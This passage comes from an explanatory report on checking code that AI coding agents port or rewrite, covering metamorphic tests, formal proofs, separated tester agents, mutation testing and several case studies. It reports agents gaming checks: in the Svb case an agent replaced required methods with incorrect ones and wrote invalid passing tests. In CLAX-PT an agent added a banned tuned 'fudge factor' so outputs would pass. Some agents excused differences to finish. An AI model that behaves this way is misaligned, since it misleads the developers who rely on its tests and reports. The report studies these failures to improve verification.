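A majority vote can go wrong even if no package has a bug, because packages may estimate different quantities. Suppose three equally large groups adopt a policy in periods 3, 4 and 5, with first-period effects of 1, 2 and 3. The average effect is 2. Suppose also that the survey in period 5 reaches twice as many people as the earlier surveys. As *How csdid compares with other DiD Stata commands* explains, csdid weights the groups by their share of the population, so its target is still 2. Two other commands, jwdid and did_imputation, weight them by the number of treated observations, so their target is (1 + 2 + 2 × 3)/4 = 2.25. A vote among the three would therefore pick 2.25.

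Working through a case by hand can settle a dispute that a vote can't. *Claude Code 33*, a summary of another of Cunningham's posts, describes how he made Claude drop the covariates, calculate the group effects by hand and compare them with csdid's output. Claude then found that it had only been subtracting the comparison group's average from the treated group's. In the homicide example, this error gives 13 − 8 = 5 instead of 1.

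### Recovering a known answer

Testers can check a program against simulated data without relying on any existing program. To compare the Stata commands, csdid's developers simulated 500 datasets, each with 1,000 units over seven periods, in which the true effects were 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0. A correct program's estimates should average close to these values, and about 95% of its 95% confidence intervals should contain them. With 500 datasets, that share can vary between about 93% and 97% by chance alone. Simulation-based calibration applies the same idea to Bayesian samplers.

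In another of their simulations, with covariates, the command eventstudyinteract overestimated the effect by 0.29 in the first period and 0.87 two periods later, and none of its intervals contained the true effect. The developers chose designs that would make such differences obvious, and the theory behind eventstudyinteract covers only complete data without covariates. The result therefore shows the risk of using the command outside its intended range and is not evidence of a coding error.

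A known answer can also show that a new program is better than the old one. HelixForge, the program that inserts mutations into real DNA data, replaces BamSurgeon, which leaves a detectable trace in the data it edits. In a test on one donor's DNA, the average error in the mutations' frequency was 0.076 with the old workflow and 0.034 with HelixForge. A test that required HelixForge to match BamSurgeon would have penalised the improvement.

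### Relations that must hold

Testers can also check a program without knowing the right answer for any input. They change the input in a way that should have a predictable effect, then check the output for that effect. In ordinary regression, for example, multiplying a predictor by 10 should divide its coefficient by 10 and leave the fitted values unchanged.

For three observations with x values of 1, 2 and 3 and y values of 3, 5 and 10, the best-fitting line has a slope of 3.5 and an intercept of −1, so the fitted values are 2.5, 6 and 9.5. Multiplying the x values by 10 changes the slope to 0.35 but leaves the fitted values the same.

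Suppose a port omits the intercept and forces the line through zero. Its slope is 43/14, or about 3.07, and the fitted values are about 3.07, 6.14 and 9.21. After the change of scale, the slope is about 0.307 and the fitted values stay the same. The port passes although every number is wrong. Adding 100 to every y value exposes the fault. The slope should stay the same, but the port's slope rises to about 45.9.

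Neither check would catch a wrong divisor in the standard error. The correct standard error of the slope is 0.866, and a port that divides by n instead of n − 2 returns 0.5. Both values shrink by a factor of 10 when x is multiplied by 10, and neither changes when y is shifted. Entering every observation twice reveals the error, because the correct value falls by half, to 0.433, while the port's value falls only to 0.354. Relations are therefore more useful when testers choose them with particular mistakes in mind.

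Real packages have broken such relations. In csdid, multiplying every sampling weight by the same very large or very small number could change some standard errors or make them disappear, until version 2.0.3 fixed this. In fect, some standard errors were too small unless the treated units came first in the data, although their order shouldn't matter. Another example is the zero from R's did package that became 0.721 after standardising.

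A correct program can also break a relation that doesn't apply to its method. Ridge regression penalises large coefficients, so changing a predictor's units changes the fit unless the program standardises the predictors first.

### What ForTress proves

Unlike these tests, a proof can cover every input of a given kind. ForTress, the system that Dai and colleagues used on CARMA, combines tests with proofs. A language model writes translation rules, ordinary code that always converts a given Fortran construction to Python in the same way. For each rule, the model tries to prove that the Python has the same meaning as the Fortran, or to find a counterexample. Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, checks the result. People check that the statement in Lean matches the actual rule and that the definitions of the two languages are accurate.

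One faulty rule translated powers directly from Fortran to Python. The integer 2 raised to the power −1 is 0 in Fortran, because integer arithmetic discards the fraction, but 0.5 in Python. Lean confirmed the counterexample, and the model then wrote a corrected rule and proved it for every integer exponent. When Claude Opus 5.5 translated the code without rules or proofs, it made the same mistake.

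Rules also prevent a model from repeating a mistake someone has already fixed. Dai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to translate 50 snippets containing Fortran's rounding functions, which round halves away from zero. It mistranslated 34.5 of them on average, compared with 46.5 for Opus 4.6.

ForTress has 193 rules and 42 Lean modules. The researchers divided the checking of the rules into 188 items, with these results:

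| Status | Items |
|---|---|
| Proved under the stated assumptions | 80 |
| Proved under additional conditions | 41 |
| Outside the Lean model or dependent on outside guarantees | 25 |
| Unfinished | 42 |

The additional conditions can matter. In Fortran, requesting items 1 to −1 of an array returns nothing, but Python counts negative positions from the end, so a direct translation may return values from the array. The proof for that rule assumes that the positions stay within the array, which another part of the program has to ensure.

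The proofs also treat numbers as exact. One of Opus 5.5's translations rounds a number by adding 0.5 and rounding down. For positive numbers, this is correct in exact arithmetic, so it would pass a proof in ForTress's model. But in double precision, adding 0.5 to the largest number below 0.5 gives exactly 1, so the function returns 1 instead of 0.

Dai and colleagues therefore still test the translated programs against the Fortran. They used 17 benchmarks from 15 scientific programs and translated 1,015 of the 1,021 routines that the benchmarks ran, about 106,000 lines. The outputs matched to the last bit in every test, under the compilers and settings they recorded. Opus 5.5 without rules or proofs matched on 13 of the 17 benchmarks. Model usage cost $960 with ForTress and $1,721 without it, and the manual part of the audit took one person about a week.

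The benchmark results are weak evidence about the value of the proofs. Two of the four benchmarks that Opus 5.5 didn't match involved uninitialised memory in the original programs. Most of the failures in the other two came from tiny differences in a compiler's mathematical functions, which exact arithmetic doesn't represent. Stronger evidence comes from the 31 rules or parts of rules that the model repaired after finding counterexamples and then proved correct.

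Even a complete proof of this kind would show only that the Python does what the Fortran does, so if the Fortran uses the wrong formula, the Python will use it too.

Other proofs, such as those Anthropic and Theorem published in October 2026, concern security properties rather than formulas. Such a proof might guarantee that a program never reads memory it shouldn't. A variance function that divides by n when it should divide by n − 1 could still satisfy that guarantee. To rule out the wrong divisor, the statement to be proved would have to include the variance formula, and someone who knows whether the data are a sample or a whole population would have to choose the formula.

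## Tests written by the agents themselves

An agent that ports a program usually writes tests for it as well. If the agent has misread a formula, it can put the same misreading into the test, and the test will pass. For example, R's arima function labels the mean "intercept", and an agent may mistake it for the constant. In the earlier example with a mean of 10, the agent's function then forecasts 18, while R forecasts 10. The agent will calculate the test's expected value the same way and get 18 again. More tests based on the same reading would also pass.

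Taking the expected values from the original program avoids this, but agents also write tests for new features and for cases that nobody has run through the original. One remedy is to have a different agent write the tests. As with a majority vote among packages, this helps less the more often the agents make the same mistake. If each agent misreads a formula in a particular way 5% of the time, wrong code passes in one case in 400 when the misreadings are independent, but in one case in 40 when the second agent repeats half of the first agent's misreadings.

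### Separate authors, shared mistakes

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Engineers at the time hoped to make critical systems safer by running several such programs and taking a majority vote. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, they had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, then ran each version on a million random inputs.

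Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two versions failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently. Some students had made equivalent logical errors without working together, apparently because parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they have more in common than the students did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.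 These were not programming tasks, so the 60% figure is weak evidence of how often two agents would misread the same formula, but it is a good reason not to assume that their errors are independent.

### How StatsClaw separates code from tests

*StatsClaw* (Qin and Xu, 2026) describes a set of prompts and configuration files that divides statistical programming among eight Claude Code agents. The agents that write the code, the simulations and the tests each get a different specification and can't communicate with one another.

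| Agent | Task | What it may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Reads all the source material and writes the three specifications | No restriction |
| Builder | Writes the program | The test and simulation specifications, including the true values in the simulations |
| Simulator | Generates data with known true values and runs the program on them | How the program works |
| Tester | Writes and runs the tests | The builder's specification and the source code |
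| Reviewer | Compares everyone's work and decides whether to release it | No restriction |

The other three agents coordinate the work, document it and publish the code.

The planner first lists every equation, symbol and assumption in the source material and restates them in its own notation. It saves this as a document that the user can check before any agent writes code. If something is unclear, the planner stops and asks. It then writes the three specifications, and the builder, simulator and tester work in parallel. If a test fails, the coordinating agent sends the details to the builder, which can try up to three times before the user has to step in. Finally, the reviewer checks that no agent read another's specification and that the tester didn't loosen any tolerance.

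The restrictions prevent some kinds of cheating. A builder with access to the true coefficient of 0.5 could write a function that returns 0.5, and a simulator with access to the algorithm could choose data that the algorithm handles easily. But the builder gets information about the tests from each failure report, so the separation weakens with every retry.

A more serious weakness is that all three specifications come from the planner. If the planner misreads R's "intercept" as the constant, it will tell the builder to compute 18 and the tester to expect 18. Qin and Xu acknowledge this and rely on the user to catch such mistakes in the planner's document, which works only if the user knows the method well enough to notice them.

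The StatsClaw demonstration is an R package for the probit model, which models yes-or-no outcomes. The user supplied a four-page description and a prompt of about 50 words. StatsClaw implemented three estimation methods and ran them on 500 simulated datasets at each of four sample sizes, for 6,000 fits in all. The maximum-likelihood estimates agreed with those from R's own probit function to within 10⁻⁸. The demonstration shows that the agents can complete the whole process. However, they were unlikely to misread probit, because it is a textbook model that R already includes.

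### Interflex: 34 passing tests and six bugs

A harder case was interflex, an R package that estimates how the effect of a treatment varies with another variable, such as age. StatsClaw translated it to Python, producing about 3,500 lines of code and 34 tests. The planner had no mathematical description to work from and inferred the package's behaviour from the R code. All 34 tests passed. The user then asked for a quality check, and the reviewer found six bugs:

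- The code for one kind of standard error combined matrices in the wrong order.
- A request for *bootstrap* standard errors, which come from refitting the model to resampled data, returned standard errors from an approximate formula instead.
- Any weighted regression using the package's "binning" method crashed.
- Any use of its "kernel" method crashed because of a faulty import.
- A plot of the data's distribution used 50 evenly spaced points instead of the data.
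- Some unused prediction code didn't do what its description said.

The bootstrap bug is a clear example of a silent error. The package accepted the request and returned plausible numbers, and bootstrap and formula-based standard errors are usually close on well-behaved data. Comparing the results with R's bootstrap might not reveal the bug, because the tolerance has to allow for random variation. Changing the random seed would reveal it, because bootstrap standard errors shift slightly with a new seed and formula-based ones don't.

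If every use of the kernel method crashed, none of the 34 tests can have run it successfully, and the same is true of weighted binning. Running each method once with each option would have exposed both crashes and required no knowledge of statistics.

The audit supports adding a second review with full access to the code. It is weaker evidence for separating code from tests, although Qin and Xu describe it as the strongest evidence for that in their paper. The separate tester's suite had missed all six bugs, and the agent that found them was the reviewer, which can see everything. The audit happened because a user asked for it. Nobody ran the same translation without the barriers, so the suggestion that an ordinary agent would have done worse is a guess.

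The account also contains two mistakes. It describes the weighted-binning fault as a crash, then says that this fault and the bootstrap fault would have produced wrong results silently. It also attributes the matrix bug to Python applying `*` (ordinary multiplication) before `@` (matrix multiplication). According to Python's language reference, the two operators have equal precedence and Python applies them from left to right.

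The order of operations changes the result. With the arrays a = [1, 2], b = [3, 4] and w = [10, 1], Python evaluates `a @ b * w` by combining a and b first, which gives 11, and then multiplying by w to get [110, 11]. If `*` came first, b times w would be [30, 4], and combining that with a would give 38. The bug in interflex may well have been real, but an agent that learned the stated rule from this account would write new bugs.

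### The fect solver that stopped too early

Qin and Xu also used StatsClaw for five days of work on their R package fect, which estimates the effects of policies from repeated observations of the same places or people. The work uncovered a fault in the existing code's stopping rule. The program improves its estimates step by step and stops when the fitted values barely change, but it measured that change as a fraction of the fitted values' overall size, which is a poor measure when the data have a large average.

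Suppose the fitted values are around 10,000, as they might be for GDP, and the tolerance is 0.001. The program then stops once a step changes the fitted values by less than about 10. If the part of the model that matters is only about 20, it could still be changing by about half its value at each step when the program stops.

The agents fixed this by subtracting the average first and checking each part of the model separately. In a test with a large average, the error in the places' individual levels fell from 0.203 to 0.0037, and the error in the estimated variance fell by a factor of more than 2,000. The size of the original fault is less clear. Qin and Xu put the error in one component at 9.4%, but their results list it as 2.99, which would be 299% if the scale is relative, as a chart labels it.

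This was a valuable find because the fault could have affected published estimates. But convergence was one of six areas the project set out to work on, and the paper doesn't report that the separate tester discovered the problem. A simple test would have exposed it in either version, because adding 10,000 to every outcome shouldn't change the estimated effect of a policy.

The separate tester clearly helped in another case. It expected that adding group effects to a model would reduce the error by more than 5%, and blocked the work when the error didn't change at all. The builder found that the code was right and the expectation was wrong. The model already gave every unit its own level, so a common level for each group of units added nothing. If each town has its own baseline, for instance, a baseline for the region can't improve the fit. The disagreement led the agents to correct their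 understanding, but an agent that trusted the test would have started changing correct code.

### When the test is wrong

HelixForge's agents edited the program in response to a false alarm from a faulty check. Checks on sampled reads can easily give false alarms. For example, a check that samples 20 reads and fails when 14 or more come from the same strand of DNA will reject about 12% of perfectly balanced sites. An agent that treats each failure as a bug in the program will try to fix code that works. HelixForge's developers concluded that someone has to ask whether the test or the program is at fault before changing either. They also ran further comparisons of their own choosing after each major change, rather than accept an agent's report that all its tests had passed.

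Tests can also pass when the code is wrong. The developer of Svb, a Rust library that compresses the raw signal from a type of DNA sequencer, used Claude Code to write much of it. According to Li and colleagues, the agent kept replacing the required methods with simpler, incorrect ones and wrote plausible-looking tests that passed but weren't valid. The developer caught these errors by reading the code at every iteration.

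The case study doesn't describe the invalid tests, but it is easy to write one for compression software. Svb uses *zigzag* encoding, which turns positive and negative numbers into non-negative ones: 0 becomes 0, −1 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2 and −2 becomes 3. Suppose an agent swaps the signs, so that 1 becomes 1 and −1 becomes 2, and makes the same mistake in the decoder. A round-trip test will pass, because the new library will still recover the original numbers from its own compressed data. Any other program that reads the compressed data will get every sign wrong. Svb's automated tests now exchange data with an existing library, which would catch this mistake.

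Xu and Qin (2026), who are not the pair behind StatsClaw, report a similar gap in *LLM-assisted development of Rust for high-performance bioinformatics software*. They rewrote some scripts that process data on how DNA folds. The Rust version passed every unit test but gave slightly different summary statistics on unusual inputs, because the agent had kept the scripts' structure and lost their rules for blank lines and field separators.

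In another case, the program read far fewer records than it should have. The input was several compressed files joined into one, and the decompressor stopped after the first without reporting an error. The agent kept proposing changes to the code that interpreted the records, although that code worked correctly. It had tested that code thoroughly, but only on the data the decompressor passed along.

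### Needless repairs

Even without a faulty test, asking an agent to look for bugs can lead it to damage correct code. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) repeatedly asked language models to find and fix bugs in short C++ programs, some correct and some not. The models received only the current code, without test results or a record of earlier changes.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started from correct programs and made one edit at a time, it broke a correct program in 29.3% of steps and repaired a broken one in 6.2%. If those rates stayed constant, about 17% of the programs would be correct in the long run. Some runs added and removed the same change indefinitely. Rewriting the whole file at each step did less damage, and when the starting programs were incorrect, repairs were slightly more frequent than damage.

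The experiment covered only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, both small and now old, so the rates don't apply to current agents. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) found a milder form of the problem in five newer models. They gave agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed in real Python projects. The agents should have left the code alone, but they edited it in 35% to 65% of cases. These figures include harmless edits, so they don't show how often the agents broke something.

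The wording of the request made a large difference:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone | GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug first | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or make no change | 80.5% | 88.5% |

The agents had to be told both to reproduce the bug and that making no change was an acceptable result. But the instruction that worked best also made them less likely to finish an incomplete fix. When Gloaguen and colleagues supplied partly fixed code, Sonnet edited it in 18.7% of cases with this instruction, compared with 29.3% when it had only the bug report.

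Agents are especially likely to make needless repairs to ports, because ports contain code that looks wrong but is correct, such as the two different divisors that the Python version of moderndive copies from R. Unlike the programs in these experiments, however, a port can be compared with its original, so it makes sense to tell the agent to change nothing unless the two outputs differ.

### A second reviewer and new tests

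The MHCflurry team found that Claude Code and Codex caught different errors when they reviewed each other's work, though the reviews sometimes led to unnecessary new code with its own bugs. Anthropic's guide to large code migrations recommends a similar arrangement. Two reviewers work in separate sessions, so they don't inherit the reasoning of the agent that wrote the code, and another agent settles disagreements.

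A separate session removes one cause of shared error, because the reviewer hasn't already adopted the first agent's interpretation. It doesn't remove errors that both models learned in training. Using models from different companies should help somewhat more, but neither source compares the two arrangements, and the evidence for both is users' experience.

Xu and Qin recommend adding at least one new test or dataset every time an agent revises the code. If the tests stay the same, an agent can keep adjusting the program until it passes them, even though it may fail any others. New data from a different source make that harder. Xu and Qin also base this advice on their own projects, without a comparison, but it is consistent with RustQC and other ports in which real data revealed faults that the first tests had missed.

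### Ready-made checks

People can also prepare the checks in advance. Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in a controlled experiment in *Rules to Tools*. They asked a DeepSeek model to repair scientific programs known to be wrong. In both groups, the model received the same written rules, including test inputs and tolerances, and could write and run its own Python code. In one group, it could also run a finished program that checked its repairs against the rules.

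| Set of tasks | Repaired with written rules | Repaired with ready-made checks |
|---|---|---|
| Eight tasks new to the checks | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Seven more new tasks | 13 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Twelve earlier tasks | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Five tasks already used to develop checks | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Across all 15 new tasks, the totals were 26 of 30 with written rules and 29 of 30 with checks. The checks did better on three tasks, the written rules did better on one, and the two tied on 11, so the difference could easily be chance. In the first set, the whole difference came from task 77 alone. The largest gain was on tasks the researchers had used while developing their checks, so it may not carry over to new ones.

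It's also unclear how the checks helped. Task 77's starting program was wrong but passed all five of its checks. The model repaired it with ordinary Python in parts of the code that the checks didn't cover. Across the 15 new tasks, the checks flagged only three of the 15 faulty starting programs. An agent that stopped when the checks passed would have left the other 12 unrepaired.

Prepared checks may still be useful for ports. The experiment left them little room to improve results, because the model repaired 26 of 30 programs on the new tasks with the written rules alone. Porting projects often lack such rules, and preparing a check forces somebody to decide what the right answer is. Ning and colleagues didn't record how long the checks took to write.

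### Locked tolerances

StatsClaw fixes the tolerances in the planner's test specification, and the reviewer checks that the tester used them. This addresses the tendency of RustQC's agents to accept differences so they could finish. A stricter version keeps the tolerances in a file that the coding agents can't edit. No published comparison shows how often either measure prevents a bad port from passing.

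Locking a tolerance doesn't ensure that it is strict enough. The user's description of the probit package required coefficients within 0.05 of R's, which would accept a slope of 0.46 when R gives 0.50. The planner tightened the limit to one in a million for the maximum-likelihood method. If it had copied the original figure, the locked tolerance would have been far too loose.

### Planting defects

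A more direct way to judge a test suite is to plant mistakes in a copy of the program, as when setting a tolerance, and see whether any test fails. Software engineers call this *mutation testing*. The tester plants one mistake at a time, and if every test still passes, the suite can't detect that kind of mistake.

This would have helped with the Python port of rpart, whose minimum group size was 21 instead of 20. Trial runs on realistic data didn't reveal the mistake. If someone had deliberately raised the setting to 22, the same runs would probably have passed again, showing that they couldn't detect a small change in that default. The obvious next step would have been to test a dataset in which a tree reaches a group of exactly the minimum size.

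Some planted changes don't affect any result. Replacing ">" with ">=" has no effect if the two values can never be equal, so missing this change doesn't reveal a gap in the tests. Someone has to tell these cases apart from real gaps, and an agent trying to finish may be too quick to call a missed change harmless.

Planted defects also can't reveal a wrong expected value. Suppose an agent ports R's variance function with a divisor of n when R uses n − 1. For the numbers 2, 3 and 10, its function returns 12.67, and its test expects that value. The agent then plants a defect by changing the divisor to n − 1. The function now returns 19, which is R's answer, and the test fails. The agent records the defect as caught, although the test has rejected correct code.

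Anthropic's guide includes a step that would prevent this. Before using a test suite to judge a port, the developer runs it on the original program, where it should pass, to check the expected values. In the variance example, R's own function would return 19 and fail the test that expects 12.67. The developer then runs the suite on deliberately broken code, where it should fail, to check whether the tests are sensitive enough to catch errors.

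A suite that passes both steps can still miss real faults, because these can differ from the ones people think to plant. For the second set of new tasks, Ning and colleagues' checks caught all seven planted faults but flagged only one of the seven programs that had failed without a planted fault. Each planted fault affected something a check measured, while the real faults were often elsewhere. Seven planted faults is also a small sample, since a suite that misses a third of such faults would still catch all seven about 6% of the time.

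Claude Code's modernization plugin combines several of these methods. Turner (2026), in *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents*, describes how it works. Claude first analyses the old code and writes down its behaviour as testable rules, each with a reference to the source. The user approves a plan, and Claude writes the new version. It then runs both programs on the same inputs, using tolerances declared in advance, and adds unusual cases of its own. Finally, it plants defects to check that the tests catch them, and gives one of three verdicts:

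- PROVEN
- PARTLY PROVEN, with a list of what is missing
- NOT PROVEN, if nothing ran, the results differ or a test fails

Separating these verdicts is useful because otherwise an agent can report success when a test never ran. Listing what is missing also helps a human reviewer see where to look. But the label "PROVEN" is misleading. It means that the programs agreed on the inputs Claude tried and that the tests caught the defects Claude planted, whereas the proofs in ForTress cover every input of a given kind. If Claude overlooks an option when it writes the rules, it may also fail to test that option or plant a defect in it. Turner gives no results from using the plugin on a scientific package, so it is unknown how often a PROVEN port contains an error.

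## How much checking agents have done without people

Checking a rewrite means choosing the reference and the test inputs, setting the tolerances, writing and running the test harness, explaining the differences, and deciding whether to accept the result. An agent did nearly all of this alone for HI.SIM, the simulator of DNA sequencing data. In harder projects, people kept some of the tasks or had to step in.

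| Task | In HI.SIM | In harder projects |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reference | The existing program was the obvious choice | People almost always chose it |
| Choosing inputs | The agent built its own workloads | StatsClaw's tests of interflex missed two crashes |
| Setting tolerances | No difference allowed | StatsClaw's planner tightened a limit of 0.05 to one in a million |
| Writing the harness | The agent wrote it | Claude wrote useful tracing tools for Henriksson but invalid tests for Svb |
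| Running it | The agent ran it | Agents do this routinely |
| Explaining differences | Any difference was a failure | rustar-aligner's agent kept undoing correct fixes |
| Accepting the result | A comparison of files decided | RustQC's agents tended to excuse small differences |

### Why HI.SIM was easy to judge

Andrew Ho asked GPT-5.2 to find, make and time improvements to HI.SIM's C code. Li and colleagues report that these changes cut the running time by 23.72%. A second pass with GPT-5.6 cut the remaining time by 9.5%, for a total reduction of 30.97%. Most of the changes were small, such as copying DNA in blocks instead of letter by letter. The agent also fixed a memory calculation that went wrong on reads with many inserted letters.

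The agent could check this work alone because the reference was the same program before the changes. The correct output was whatever the old version produced, so the agent didn't have to set a tolerance or justify small differences.

Choosing the inputs still took judgement. The benchmark's four workloads used two synthetic genomes and the genomes of a bacterium and a yeast. Reads averaged 15,000 letters, with errors in about 1% of letters. One of the agent's changes was a shortcut for reads without errors. If errors occur independently at that rate, a read of average length has less than a 1 in 10⁶⁵ chance of having none, so the benchmark would practically never use the shortcut. The agent may have tested it separately, but identical output on these four workloads is no evidence that the shortcut works.

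### A cosmology solver built in days

*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a harder job that Anthropic delegated with a less exact standard. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program that predicts the statistical pattern of the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. The reference was CLASS, an established C program. The new version is in JAX so that it can calculate gradients.

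Mishra-Sharma chose CLASS as the reference and set a target of agreement within 0.1%, because CLASS and the other standard program, CAMB, typically agree to about that level. Claude wrote tests based on CLASS and ran them as it worked. It kept a log of failed approaches so that later sessions wouldn't repeat them. Mishra-Sharma, who is not a specialist in such programs, sometimes checked progress by phone.

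Within a few days, the main outputs agreed with CLASS to within 1%. Similar projects have taken researchers months or years. But that agreement is up to ten times looser than the target, and in some regimes it is still not good enough, so Mishra-Sharma doesn't consider the program ready for production use.

For a while, the agent's tests were weak because they used only one set of cosmological parameters. If that set has a matter density of 0.3 and the agent writes 0.3 into a formula where the matter density should be, every test passes, but the program is wrong for any other matter density. The agent also confused conventions for describing small variations in density, and spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted at once.

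Agents sometimes stop before finishing a long task. Mishra-Sharma suggests prompting the agent in a loop, up to 20 times, to check whether it has really met the target. This works best when the target is a number the agent can measure.

### Fifteen problems in CLAX-PT

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) records how much help an agent needed on a related project. Nguyen, a cosmologist, supervised Claude Code for 57 sessions over 12 working days while it wrote CLAX-PT, a program of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. The agent used the Sonnet and Opus models. The reference implementation was CLASS-PT, another C program. Nguyen required tests before code and banned "fudge factors", numbers tuned only to make a test pass.

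Nguyen logged 15 problems. The agent solved ten alone, usually by comparing intermediate values with CLASS-PT until it found where they diverged. In one case it had stored a matrix by rows where the reference stored it by columns. Nguyen sped up work on two more by noticing that some results had the wrong overall size, which comparing the curves' shapes doesn't show. The agent could not solve the other three.

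The mistake that wasted the most effort was a wrong design. Sound waves in the early universe left a preferred spacing between galaxies, which later motions blurred. Astronomers infer a galaxy's distance from its redshift, which also depends on the galaxy's own motion, so the blurring they see is different along the line of sight and across it. CLASS-PT has two versions of the blurring calculation. The agent found both and followed the simpler one, which blurs equally in every direction.

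Six of the nine outputs were then wrong by 8% to 86%. Over 33 sessions the agent adjusted one coefficient after another, and each change improved one output while making another worse. This couldn't work because no single coefficient is right at every scale. As a simplified example, suppose that clustering has a strength of 1 across the line of sight and 3 along it, and that at one scale blurring preserves 80% of the first and 40% of the second. The correct average is (0.8 + 1.2)/2 = 1.0. A program that applies the average blurring to both gets 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so its result has to be multiplied by a coefficient of 0.83. At another scale, where blurring preserves 90% and 70%, the correct average is 1.5 and the program gets 1.6, so the coefficient has to be 0.94.

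Nguyen asked the agent to consider whether its design could represent the physics at all. The agent defended the design and went back to adjusting coefficients. It changed its approach only when Nguyen pointed out that the blurring depends on direction, and proposed calculating the clustering at several angles before averaging. The agent rebuilt the code in one session. Four of the six outputs then passed, and the other two were off by 1% to 2%.

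The agent repaired those two outputs with a fudge factor. It multiplied a correction term by an adjustable number, tried values between 0 and 1, found that 0.27 brought all nine outputs within 1% of the reference, and saved the change. Its instructions banned fudge factors, but it treated the number as a free parameter of an existing formula. When Nguyen asked what 0.27 stood for, the agent confirmed that the number appeared neither in CLASS-PT nor in any derivation. Setting it to zero pushed other outputs more than 1% off, which suggested that the factor was compensating for a fault elsewhere.

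The last fault to find was that the simplest part of the calculation still blurred equally in every direction. Nguyen identified the correct formula, and the agent moved that part into the loop over angles. The change took three lines, and all nine outputs then passed without any tuned numbers.

The count of ten is uncertain. Nguyen's itemised list includes the introduction of the 0.27, a new fault, among the events solved by the agent alone. The development log doesn't show who proposed each fix, so the classification depends on Nguyen's memory and the agent's review of the sessions. Nguyen also says that 0.27 would give wrong predictions for other cosmological parameters but reports no test that showed this, even though the tests were meant to cover several sets of parameters from the start.

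Nguyen recommends calling in a person after five to ten sessions without steady progress. That would have exposed the wrong design at about session 30 instead of session 56.

### ReCodeAgent and its own tests

Larger studies have measured how well agents test translations of ordinary software. In *ReCodeAgent*, Ibrahimzada, Kroening and colleagues (2026) used four agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to translate 118 open-source projects between programming languages. One agent translated the code and its tests. Another ran the tests and wrote more for functions the translated tests didn't reach. The researchers then ran a separate set of validated tests they had hidden from the agents.

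For 100 of the projects, a translated test suite already existed. For the other 18, the hidden tests can be compared directly with the agents' own translations of the same original tests.

| Tests | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests, all 118 projects | 1,822 of 2,107 | 86.5% |
| Hidden tests, 18 projects | 1,381 of 1,484 | 93.1% |
| Agents' translations of the tests, same 18 projects | 1,456 of 1,484 | 98.1% |
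| New tests written by the agents, all projects | 3,629 of 3,642 | 99.6% |

On the 18 projects, the agents' own tests gave a pass rate five points higher than the hidden tests did. Some of that gap came from mistakes in the hidden tests. In one project, 57 hidden tests failed, and the researchers traced one failure to a test that passed a list to a function where the original test passed two separate strings. The agents had translated the original test correctly.

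The 99.6% figure is the least informative. Two people examined 502 of the agents' new tests and judged that only 71.1% were effective, meaning they ran code no earlier test had reached. Stats, a library of statistical functions, passed all 121 hidden tests and all 320 of the agents' new ones, but the original and new tests together never ran about a fifth of its lines.

Removing the testing agent lowered the pass rate on hidden tests by 30.3 percentage points. But this also removed the reports the translating agent used to decide what to repair, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from losing a separate tester.

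### MatchFixAgent and the decision to accept

In *MATCHFIXAGENT*, Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) used a system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge whether 2,219 translated functions were equivalent to the originals. The system analysed each pair in six ways, then wrote and ran tests before giving a verdict. It reached verdicts for 99.2% of the pairs, while the older tools it was compared with reached verdicts for 71.6%.

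The two agreed on 72.8% of the pairs for which both gave a verdict. People examined 145 of the disagreements and found MatchFixAgent right in 60.7% of them. If those cases are typical and every shared verdict was right, MatchFixAgent was right about 89% of the time. That estimate is probably too high, because both could be wrong about the same function. On one collection of translations into Rust, MatchFixAgent was right in only 12.5% of the examined disagreements.

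One of its shortcuts is risky for statistical code. If two functions have similar enough branches and loops, the system treats their control flow as equivalent without using the language model to check. It has a similar shortcut for how data move through a function. A variance function that divides by n has the same branches, loops and variables as one that divides by n − 1, so the other analyses or the tests would have to catch the mistake.

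MatchFixAgent also repaired 134 of 265 faulty translations, leaving about half for a person or a better agent to fix.

### Faults in the checking itself

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) covers agents that write finite-element programs, which engineers use to calculate things like stress in a structure. It lists six kinds of failure in the agents' own checks: poor coverage, generic consistency checks, ineffective assertions, checks that aren't independent of the code, tests adjusted to accommodate the code, and changes made after testing and not retested.

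People make mistakes in test harnesses too. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study that used agents to rebuild old software, reports 28 defects in the researchers' own verifier. Of these, 24 made it reject correct work and two made it accept incorrect work. The researchers had at first blamed the model in all but one case.

Four of the researchers' tolerances were too strict for the methods the specification required the agent to use. Running the reference program through the verifier hadn't revealed this, because a reference can pass by using a more accurate method. The researchers found the problem by solving every case with the required methods and measuring the error. For a port, this would mean checking that the required algorithm can meet the tolerance before asking an agent to meet it.

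### Finding planted errors in policy papers

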